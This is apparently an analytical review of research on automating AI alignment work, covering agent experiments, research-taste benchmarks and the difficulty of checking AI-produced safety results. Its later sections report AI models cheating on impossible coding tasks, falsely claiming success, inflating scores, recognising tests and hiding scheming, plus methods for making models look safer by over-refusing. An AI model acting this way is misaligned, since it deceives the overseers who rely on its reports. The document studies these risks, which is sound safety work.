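The two Anthropic studies seem to disagree about whether human ideas help agents. Wen and colleagues' agents did better with assigned starting directions, which were hints such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Agents with these hints scored 0.97, while the team without them scored a little under 0.7, still almost three times the researchers' score. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found that the agents did no better with human ideas.

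Agents in the first study got deliberately vague directions and had to come up with their own methods, while those in the second got a researcher's complete written plan and had to implement it faithfully before changing it. Wen and colleagues had seen something similar while developing their system, when they gave agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The agents performed much worse, partly because they had committed to many ideas that sounded good but didn't work. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance. These trials were informal, but they suggest that a broad hint can help where a detailed plan doesn't.

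Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for fixing a model's tendency to comply with disguised harmful requests. The agents explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run nearly all their proposals belonged to the same family. They still did no worse than other teams, probably because the literature on a well-known fault already contains a good type of solution that every team finds. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such solution, since most of the published methods that the researchers tuned scored only around 0.2, so it was riskier there for all the agents to crowd onto one idea.

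The agents without human guidance in the second study could still draw on human ideas by reading the survey of published methods. When the researchers removed the survey in a single test run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues say their experiment tests only whether a person needs to choose which idea to start with, not whether human ideas help.

The evidence that assigned directions help is also thinner, because it comes from one team of nine agents with directions and one without. Even if the benefit is real, writing a vague sentence or two for each agent takes perhaps an hour, against 800 hours of agent work, so it wouldn't do much to tie an organisation's output to its headcount.

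### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They obtained the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

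One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. This is close to alignment because personality affects whether a model cheats or takes unauthorised actions. The other, a more general machine learning question, was how to build a detector that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

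Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including large literature reviews, repairs to their computing set-up and hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

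But the papers were poor. On a six-point scale, the personality paper received a 2 ("reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The reviewer of the detector paper, Viet Nguyen, objected mainly to its logic. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The paper offered a simpler detector instead, but he thought it was either the same as an existing method or a fraction of another. The detector also performed much worse on real changes in data than on the artificial ones that the agent had mostly used.

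David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, couldn't see what problem it solved. Its main result was that controlling traits through the model's parameters worked no better than an existing technique. The agent had picked the five traits by hand, without a principled reason. It had also trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the traits partly by counting those words, which made the measure close to circular. The training dataset was small, and Africa found the writing so hedged that he struggled to tell what the agent had done.

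Both reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. The agents' problems began when experiments gave negative results. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 or so hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

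The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They didn't collect better data or start again.

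Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing, unlike the agents in the Anthropic studies that tried to inflate their scores. The paper-writing agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This honesty probably contributed to the rejections, because an agent that gives up on a hypothesis after a weak test ends up with a careful paper that has little to report.

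The researchers repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, but it had many of the same problems. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team also disclosed that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The requirement to write a paper may have encouraged the agents to present a failed search as a negative finding. Six days is also far less than the months that the original authors spent, although the agents left much of their budget unused. These caveats make it hard to say how often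 agents would fail on open questions, but they do little to weaken the reviewers' detailed criticisms of the two papers.

### What a score provides, and who builds it

The most important difference between the studies seems to be what people had prepared for the agents. Model strength alone doesn't explain the contrast, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, repaired the known faults and wrote the rejected papers. An agent with a benchmark learned soon after each attempt whether the new method was better than the last, so it could succeed even if 149 of 150 attempts failed. An agent with only a verdict of "reject" couldn't tell which of two bad drafts was closer to a good one. It also had to work out for itself whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak, which takes research judgement.

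The studies also differ in difficulty. Improving on an untrained model is easier than writing a publishable paper, and the agents repairing faults had published remedies to build on. Adding a score to one of the failed projects would directly test how much the missing score mattered. Someone could collect real datasets on which a model's accuracy is known to have fallen, hide them from the agent, and automatically grade each detector on them. If Opus 4.8 then produced a good detector, the missing score would explain most of the failure.

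Building that score would take human work, and Chen and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the fault. At that rate, covering ten faults with four to six benchmarks each would mean reading 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting rejected benchmarks.

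The choice of benchmarks largely determined whether the results were useful. When one team of agents optimised for a single benchmark, on resisting instructions hidden in documents, it closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the winning method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A model can look safer simply by refusing more requests, so in the experiments that tackled all ten faults together, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. In one of these experiments, this rule excluded the highest-scoring method, which had 48 points, compared with 22 for the best acceptable one.

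This preparation happens once per problem, so the human work doesn't grow with the number of agents. That favours organisations with a lot of compute, but only until the agents can no longer improve the score. In a week-long run on a larger model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. Higher scores can also stop corresponding to better behaviour. On deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the independent audit as the top-ranked one, although Chen and colleagues checked this for only two faults and a few methods for each.

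This supports Wen and colleagues' view that the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations. Designing evaluations is a narrower job than doing the whole project, and one good evaluation can keep many agents busy for days. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can build a test for it. Chen and colleagues list new and rare faults as the first way their approach could fail, because agents would have no score to improve.

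## Can AI agents choose research problems and directions without people?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model is honest only when it believes someone is checking. She has to judge whether this worry deserves months of work more than her other worries do. Then she has to turn it into a question an experiment can answer, for instance by deciding what evidence would show that the model believes someone is checking. After each result, she has to decide what to try next.

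People call all of these judgements "research taste", but an agent could be good at one and bad at the others. Choosing the next experiment is the easiest to measure because results arrive within hours or days. Evidence on the judgements that come before it is much harder to get.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested this judgement on its own researchers' work. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which they had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. From these, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later had to backtrack. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won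 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The test behind the 64% used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If you compared two equally good doctors only on patients whom the first had misdiagnosed, the second would look better. Anthropic acknowledges this, and reports in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. An equally good colleague would probably lose most of those comparisons too, so neither figure alone shows whether Claude's judgement is better or worse than the researchers'.

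Together they allow a rough estimate. Suppose a fraction f of research moments resemble the detours, the rest resemble the strong moves, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then win this share of all comparisons:

0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

To win half of them, it would need f to be about 68%, meaning that Anthropic's researchers go astray at about two moments in three, which seems unlikely. The estimate ignores middling moments, which neither set contains.

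Using Claude as the judge is another weakness. The judge rarely preferred Claude's suggestions on the 127 strong moves, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply favour them. But on the detours, the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's, so only the researcher's plan had visible failures. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models faced the same moments. With only 129 moments, the gain is about two standard errors.

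Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided the problem of untried plans by running every experiment. They wrote eight automatically scored AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only described experiments, and a separate agent coded and ran them, using up to 40 hours on one GPU. They also hired 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best attempt at each as the baseline. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 GPU-hours where the expert needs 20 has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

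Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much compute they used, have doubled about every 15 months.

On problems with a score, then, an organisation can apparently get this judgement by buying compute, and can get more of it from the same model by buying more. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as Jaffe and Sherburn let it use more inference compute to think about its experiments. This favours the compute-share model, because better choices also let an organisation learn more from the same experiment compute.

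Models' advantage over people shrinks when they have no score to check their progress against. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data that models normally used to check their progress, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and it may exaggerate the gap with people because the experts had worked with the score. Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored smaller gains, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

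The tasks didn't require much originality. Another model classified 540 of the submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. People may not invent things in forty hours on one GPU, so the benchmark can't show whether they would do better where invention matters.

### Turning a worry into a testable question

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) calls this step formalisation. Africa, who also reviewed the rejected personality paper, gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. The definition has to be precise enough for someone to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing. The personality paper failed at this step because its measure of traits was nearly circular.

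Africa described the quantitative evidence on this skill as "Thin!" in March 2026, and there is still no direct measure of it for alignment. The closest evidence comes from general AI research. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, took 152 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for talks, and tested whether agents would make the same decisions as the papers' authors. They split each paper into three separate tasks:

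- Given the papers that the authors cited and a broad topic such as "agent safety", the agent had to come up with an idea.
- Given the authors' idea, it had to design the experiments.
- Given the idea, the experiments and the results, it had to write the paper.

The researchers turned each original paper into a checklist and had a model mark whether the agent's version contained each element, with half marks for a partial match. A score of 1 means the agent's version contained every element. Ideas from the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 0.15. The best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, but the researchers picked it afterwards by its score, which an agent working alone couldn't do. Experiment design scored 0.36 and paper writing 0.65.

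Agents were better at finding the general problem than at working out what to do about it. In the best ideas, 42% of the checklist items about the problem matched fully, compared with 12% of those about the method. The agents mostly built ideas by combining parts of papers they had read, and their experiments tended to use popular models and standard measures rather than ones designed for the question. In samples of 20 papers per type, ideas for empirical studies scored 0.49, ideas for new methods 0.32, and ideas for new benchmarks 0.18. The benchmark score matters most here because designing tests is the work that agents left to people in the alignment studies.

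Si and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.5, an old model, because its training data ended before the papers appeared, so it couldn't have memorised them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored similarly on part of the data, but none of the three is among the strongest current models.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, and the researchers compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers about 18% as often as the human papers matched one another. They shared problems and motivations with the human papers far more often than they shared methods. For example, one human team trained a small set of added parameters so that a model could adapt to a changing environment without forgetting what it knew. An AI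 proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and had it look up similar past situations. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the best available agents may score higher here too.

### Deciding which problems matter

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest to testing this judgement in alignment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Models then had to predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most others did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would be right 77% of the time.

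The human figure of 77% is the rate at which other researchers agreed on relatively clear cases, after a discussion. When the ten researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The final benchmark kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one reader objected that the models had no such discussion, and an author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, which is little time for deciding how to spend four months.

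Some of Fable 5's errors came from a specific bias. Claude wrote each proposal in answer to a question, such as why defences that pass a test fail in real use. Researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models seem to have rewarded close answers anyway. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging by its overall score, it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A developer might be able to fix such a bias quite easily. But Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5 and does very well on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

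The benchmark also starts from problems that people chose. Most of its questions came from proposals that professional researchers wrote for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. No study has yet asked agents to survey the whole field and name its most important neglected problem, and the answers would be hard to grade.

In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. But the researchers had picked these two from 40, so the 37th place partly reflects their own taste.

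### Is agreement with people the right test?

Most of these studies reward a model for choosing what a person chose, which would penalise an agent with a better idea than the authors had. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue that an author's choice isn't objectively correct. They gave models the goals and results of recent machine learning papers, along with two possible next directions for each, one from that paper's authors and one from a similar paper. In a pilot, ten people picked the authors' direction in 61% of 95 choices. If people can't reliably guess what the authors would do next, a model's failure to guess it is weak evidence of poor research judgment.

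Zhong and colleagues checked whether unusual AI proposals were good ideas that people had missed. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, AI proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points below the human papers they matched. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points below comparable human papers, so on average the unusual ideas were worse. But the reviewers recognized 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings. Also, the model whose ideas matched human papers most often, Llama 4 Scout, received the lowest ratings, so resemblance to human work is a poor measure of an individual model's quality.

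A better way to judge a choice between research directions is to carry out both and see which works. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), two attempts at a task share the same beginning, then take different directions and run to the end. Taste is the ability to pick the more successful direction before seeing either outcome. Under this definition a model can beat the people who set the test, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal. But the method requires an outcome that someone can score, and whether a worry about future AI systems deserved attention may not become clear for years, if ever. For such questions, Baig and colleagues see no alternative to human judgement as the standard. Tests against that standard can show whether an agent could stand in for a typical researcher, but not whether it would choose better.

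### Is judgement the scarce skill?

Africa divides alignment research into four kinds of work and expects automation to reach them at very different times. The forecasts date from March 2026.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly all automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for a particular ability | Largely automated for experiments by about mid-2027 if recent trends hold, later for theory |
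| Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test it | AI help perhaps doubles people's output, with no larger change for 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which risks the field should work on | Probably last |

The order follows from what makes a task easy to automate: a clear specification, an easy way to check the answer, quick feedback, plenty of training data and little need to combine different fields. Formalisation lacks most of these. Africa also reports that researchers on three of the five agendas in his organisation were explicitly still looking for the right precise question. He concludes that as experiments get cheaper, senior researchers with good judgement become much more valuable, and that funders should stop paying mainly for people who implement other people's ideas.

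Good judgment about what to work on would be worth more if agents let each researcher run more projects. Suppose one researcher's chosen projects succeed one time in five and another's one time in ten. If each runs 10 projects a year, the first has one more success than the second. If agents let each run 100, she has ten more. She is still only twice as productive as her colleague, but an employer would now pay much more to have her.

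Compute can sometimes make up for the difference, because the weaker judge would have as many successes if given twice as many projects. This costs only money if an automatic score can pick out the successes. Otherwise, someone has to read 200 results to find the 20 that matter, which takes the same judgement that was missing at the start.

Anthropic argues that judgement about which problems to pursue matters less than it seems. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Anthropic adds that research taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

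The first argument is about building more capable models and only partly applies to alignment. Engineers notice when a training run breaks because it crashes or its score falls, but a model that has learned to deceive its testers may look better than before. The agents that repaired ten faults fit Anthropic's description, but someone had already identified the faults. Choosing among ideas seems to be getting harder even at Anthropic, which says its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas than it can pursue.

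The second argument has better support, though the support is uneven. Models have improved very quickly at choosing experiments where a score exists. It is uncertain whether this improvement will spread to problems without a score, as a *TASTE* co-author told readers, and Opus 5's near-chance result suggests that it hasn't spread far yet. Africa also thinks a sudden change is possible. He thinks taste might be a product of reasoning and search, in which case better general reasoning would improve it, and that new ways to check claims about alignment could make formalisation much easier to automate. He has low confidence in his advice to hire many people with good taste.

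### If only a few people have good judgement

If Africa is right, headcount alone is not enough to predict research output. Suppose a frontier developer has 100 alignment researchers and a group of universities has 50, but each has ten people who are good at choosing problems. By headcount, the developer would produce twice as much research. If output is limited by the number of people who choose problems well, the two would produce about the same amount. If three of the universities' ten then moved to the developer, it would produce almost twice as much as the universities, though its share of all researchers would barely change.

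How much of the world's research those 20 people could steer depends partly on how much time they must spend supervising agents. Choosing directions may itself take little time, as with the vague starting directions in Wen and colleagues' project.

Their influence can also extend beyond their employer. The 93 human proposals behind *TASTE* came from staff at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Each was a plan for a four-month project by one or two fellows in Anthropic's programme, with up to $15,000 of compute a month. An outside researcher with a good idea can therefore direct work that runs on a developer's budget. That work would be credited to the developer if it were counted by whose compute it used, but to the outsider if it were counted by who chose the problem.

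There is little evidence about how rare good judgement is. In Baig and colleagues' study, ten researchers' initial rates of agreement with their peers ranged from 45% to 61%. That range is too narrow, and the sample too small, to identify a gifted few. Senior researchers with more time might agree more. But if experts can't tell in advance which of two proposals is better, an organisation can't reliably hire the people who can, and a field does better to support many people who think differently.

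Extra agents may be a poor substitute for that variety. On 24 of Trehan and Chopra's 80 questions, at least four of the eight models tested preferred the same direction, one the authors hadn't chosen, whichever order the options came in. Those models came from several companies. A developer that runs thousands of copies of one model would presumably get even less variety, unless people told the copies to explore different directions.

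## Can AI-produced alignment results be trusted without human judgement?

Agents can pick a sensible problem, run careful experiments and still draw the wrong conclusion. If nobody can detect the error, the extra research adds little, even if it was cheap. Computers can confirm some results without human judgement. Even experts judge some other results badly, and asking more experts may not help. An agent can make such errors honestly, by misreading its evidence or writing what reviewers tend to like. Deliberate sabotage, which Bowkis and colleagues set aside, would require much stricter checks.

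### From proofs to judgement calls

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from Leike. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, because people recognise a good answer even when they can't say what makes it good. On the rest, the hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed.

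| Kind of task | Example | What settles whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a theorem | A program that checks each step |
| Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Deciding whether a photo shows a bus | Nearly everyone agrees on sight |
| Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Deciding what an honesty test shows about a more powerful model | Expert opinion, which may be wrong in a consistent way |

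Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem than ordinary ones, which tend to cancel out. If nine reviewers each judge correctly 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 90% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, less often than a single reviewer.

Whole fields have shared misconceptions of this kind. Most 19th-century physicists believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that individual scientists often judge poorly, but that science progresses because later tests expose their mistakes. This correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

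Some mathematical results can be checked without human judgement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points to proof assistants such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows. FunSearch made mathematical advances in a similar way, by having a language model write programs and keeping only those that scored well when run. Results are less reliable where no such check exists. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded the agent's work. Even a physical experiment may not settle the matter. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

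Ding and colleagues also examined what outsiders could check in 24 research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had released the random starting values or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems fed their results back into their next experiments, but in seven of these the feedback was only a mechanical re-run. The one system with outside validation was older than language-model agents. The survey covers AI research in general. Its rates are approximate because its raters agreed less often about some of these judgements than about whether code was available.

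### What a safety assessment has to establish

The agents that repaired known faults had a fairly crisp task, since a benchmark scored every attempt. The overall safety assessment has to determine whether the next model is safe to use, which no benchmark can settle. Whether the assessment is a formal written case, a risk report or one person's judgement, its estimate of the risk of scheming should be calibrated. If assessors put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred models, about one of them should turn out to be scheming.

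Bowkis and colleagues worry about a team that gets a low risk estimate that is wrong. A team with a high but accurate estimate knows it has failed to align its model and can hold the model back.

In one sketch of an automated programme, each model helps to assess its successor, so a mistake can carry forward. If every generation had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing its assessment, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 20 generations would be about 18%. If the next model will do alignment research, the assessors must also judge whether anyone will be able to evaluate its work.

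Judging what the available measurements show is one of two parts of the assessment that are especially hard to supervise. Suppose researchers deliberately train a model to lie, then build a detector that reads the model's internal activity and catches 95% of its lies. To rely on the detector for the next model, someone has to judge whether a model that learnt to lie on its own would show the same internal activity when it lies. Testing this directly would require already knowing when that model lies, which is what the detector was meant to find out. Capabilities research, which tries to make models more powerful, has less of this problem because benchmarks measure something close to what developers want, such as better code.

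The other hard part is combining the evidence. Every study leaves some doubt about its conclusion, and studies that share methods or assumptions are open to some of the same doubts. An assessor who ignores this overlap will be too confident in the overall conclusion, even if each study's stated uncertainty is accurate.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

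Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer before any testing, so that about 1,000 of 2,000 such models are schemers. Schemers pass each study half the time, and the other models always pass. If the ten studies are independent, about one schemer passes all ten (1,000 / 2¹⁰), along with all 1,000 honest models. A model with ten passes therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

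Now suppose all ten studies assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a schemer behaves well in every study. Of the 1,000 schemers, 100 now pass all ten, and about one of the other 900 passes by luck. The risk is 101 out of 1,101, or about 9%, roughly 90 times the first estimate.

| Studies passed | Estimated risk if assessors treat the studies as independent | Risk allowing for the shared assumption |
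|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After ten studies, another ten barely change the real risk but make the naive estimate of it a thousand times smaller. Agents that produce many such studies can therefore make an organisation more confident while giving it little more reason to be. One study of a different kind could reduce the risk more than any number of further studies like the first ten. If it halved the chance that the shared assumption was false, the risk would fall to 4.8%.

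The calculation is easy only because the example states the shared assumption and its probability. Real assessors have to find the overlaps, and more research gives them more places to look. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 papers form almost 500,000. Checking pairs isn't enough either, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. For example, three studies might share a software quirk that causes errors in either exactly two of them or none, with all four possibilities equally likely. Learning whether one study is wrong then doesn't change the probability that either of the others is wrong, but learning about two tells you about the third. Someone comparing the studies two at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that all three are independent.

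The overlap can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that today's models can't manipulate their own training to protect their goals (gradient hacking). If a later model learnt to do this, all those papers' conclusions would become doubtful at once.

An assessor could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers to simplify the overlaps, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement of what was important. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on the others. Safety engineers have proposed them for mapping this kind of overlap, but they help only with dependencies that someone has thought of.

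### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

People make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to find.

Training on human approval teaches an agent to produce research that looks right to the people judging it, so the errors that survive are those the judges miss. Suppose agents make 100 errors, 50 of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 50 in all. If training then removes the errors they caught, 45 of the 50 that remain are of the kind that is hard to see. A second review by the same people would catch only 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%. Human researchers also write to please their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training pushes agents further in this direction.

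Agents also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might name a test file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A researcher who knows about that mistake can easily correct it. But models can also recognise an author from subtle features of a text, so they could detect a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

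Third, copies of one model share weights, training data and any bias in how their developer scored their answers. Ten human teams share fewer of these influences, though they also have blind spots in common.

Fourth, agents produce a lot of research. An assessment that draws on much more research has more hidden overlaps to deal with, and reviewers under pressure to get through it all may accept more of it on trust.

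The last reason applies mainly to systems much more capable than people, whose arguments may use concepts that nobody can follow. Formal proof partly solves this problem, since a program can check a proof that no person understands. Someone would still have to judge whether the theorem's definitions matched what people meant by a safe system.

There is some evidence for the general worry. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they clearly hadn't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, where by default Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. But the developers could count these cases because they were easy to detect, and Bowkis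 and colleagues agree that many current errors are easy to detect.

Nobody seems to have measured whether equally careful reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. Until someone runs it, the five reasons are plausible, but we don't know how large their effects are. The two rejected AI papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned are weak evidence that errors in AI research aren't harder to catch, since expert reviewers found the papers' main faults without much trouble. But those agents weren't trying to hide anything, and the reviewers had worked on the same questions themselves.

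Mistakes matter more once agents invent the measures as well as the methods, because a flaw in a measure would affect every later study that used it.

### When the decisive test could be a catastrophe

Most fields find their mistakes by trying things out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that alignment research often can't do this. Researchers usually have to give up some safety to get more direct feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct test of whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing the drug on cells in a dish harms nobody, but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

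The note compares this with training an AI to make money. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and a failure at one step seldom prevents another attempt. Even very fuzzy tasks have consequences that people can eventually measure. For example, it may be hard to tell whether an idea for making models more capable is good, but benchmark scores will eventually show whether it works.

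Alignment research can't safely rely on feedback from deployment, since a company can't release a dangerous superintelligent system and adjust it afterwards. Safer tests can also mislead, because an agent rewarded for research that looks good to reviewers may learn to produce research that looks good whether or not it is correct. The note claims only that the feedback in capabilities research is safe, not that the research is safe overall. It concludes that automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable.

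Carlsmith similarly argues that a developer can restart a training run spoiled by a faulty idea, but a company persuaded by a faulty argument to release a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

One reader of the note replies that AI progress has been fast but very continuous so far, so methods that work on one model should mostly work on the next. According to the note, its whole argument may depend on whether progress is continuous and on how much today's experiments can teach us about systems more capable than people. Continuous progress would help a great deal with faults that grow gradually, because researchers could watch them grow. It would help less if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly, because its earlier behaviour would have given no warning.

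The argument also doesn't apply to a lot of alignment research. Anyone can test directly whether a current model flatters its users or invents facts, and doing so harms nobody. The decisive test is dangerous only when the claim is about a system that could do serious damage.

### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith agrees that alignment research is unusually hard to evaluate, and suggests an order in which to automate it. He separates empirical from conceptual research by how others can check an idea, however it came about. The easiest work to check is what he calls "number go up", where a metric either improves or doesn't. Empirical alignment research is usually harder to check, because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, which hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. But biologists and physicists have a good record of settling such questions.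 People often keep disagreeing about conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy or about the future. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research because experiments and mathematics could test it.

Much alignment research is empirical. One team found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Another found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without stopping it. Other researchers can repeat such experiments quickly and test rival explanations. Carlsmith therefore expects agents to take over empirical work first. Developers could then run a great many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research.

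He gives several examples. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to arrive at them. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. Or they could train a model on problems of difficulty one and test it on problems of difficulty two. If its work there is reliable, that is some reason to trust it at difficulty three, where nobody can check the answers.

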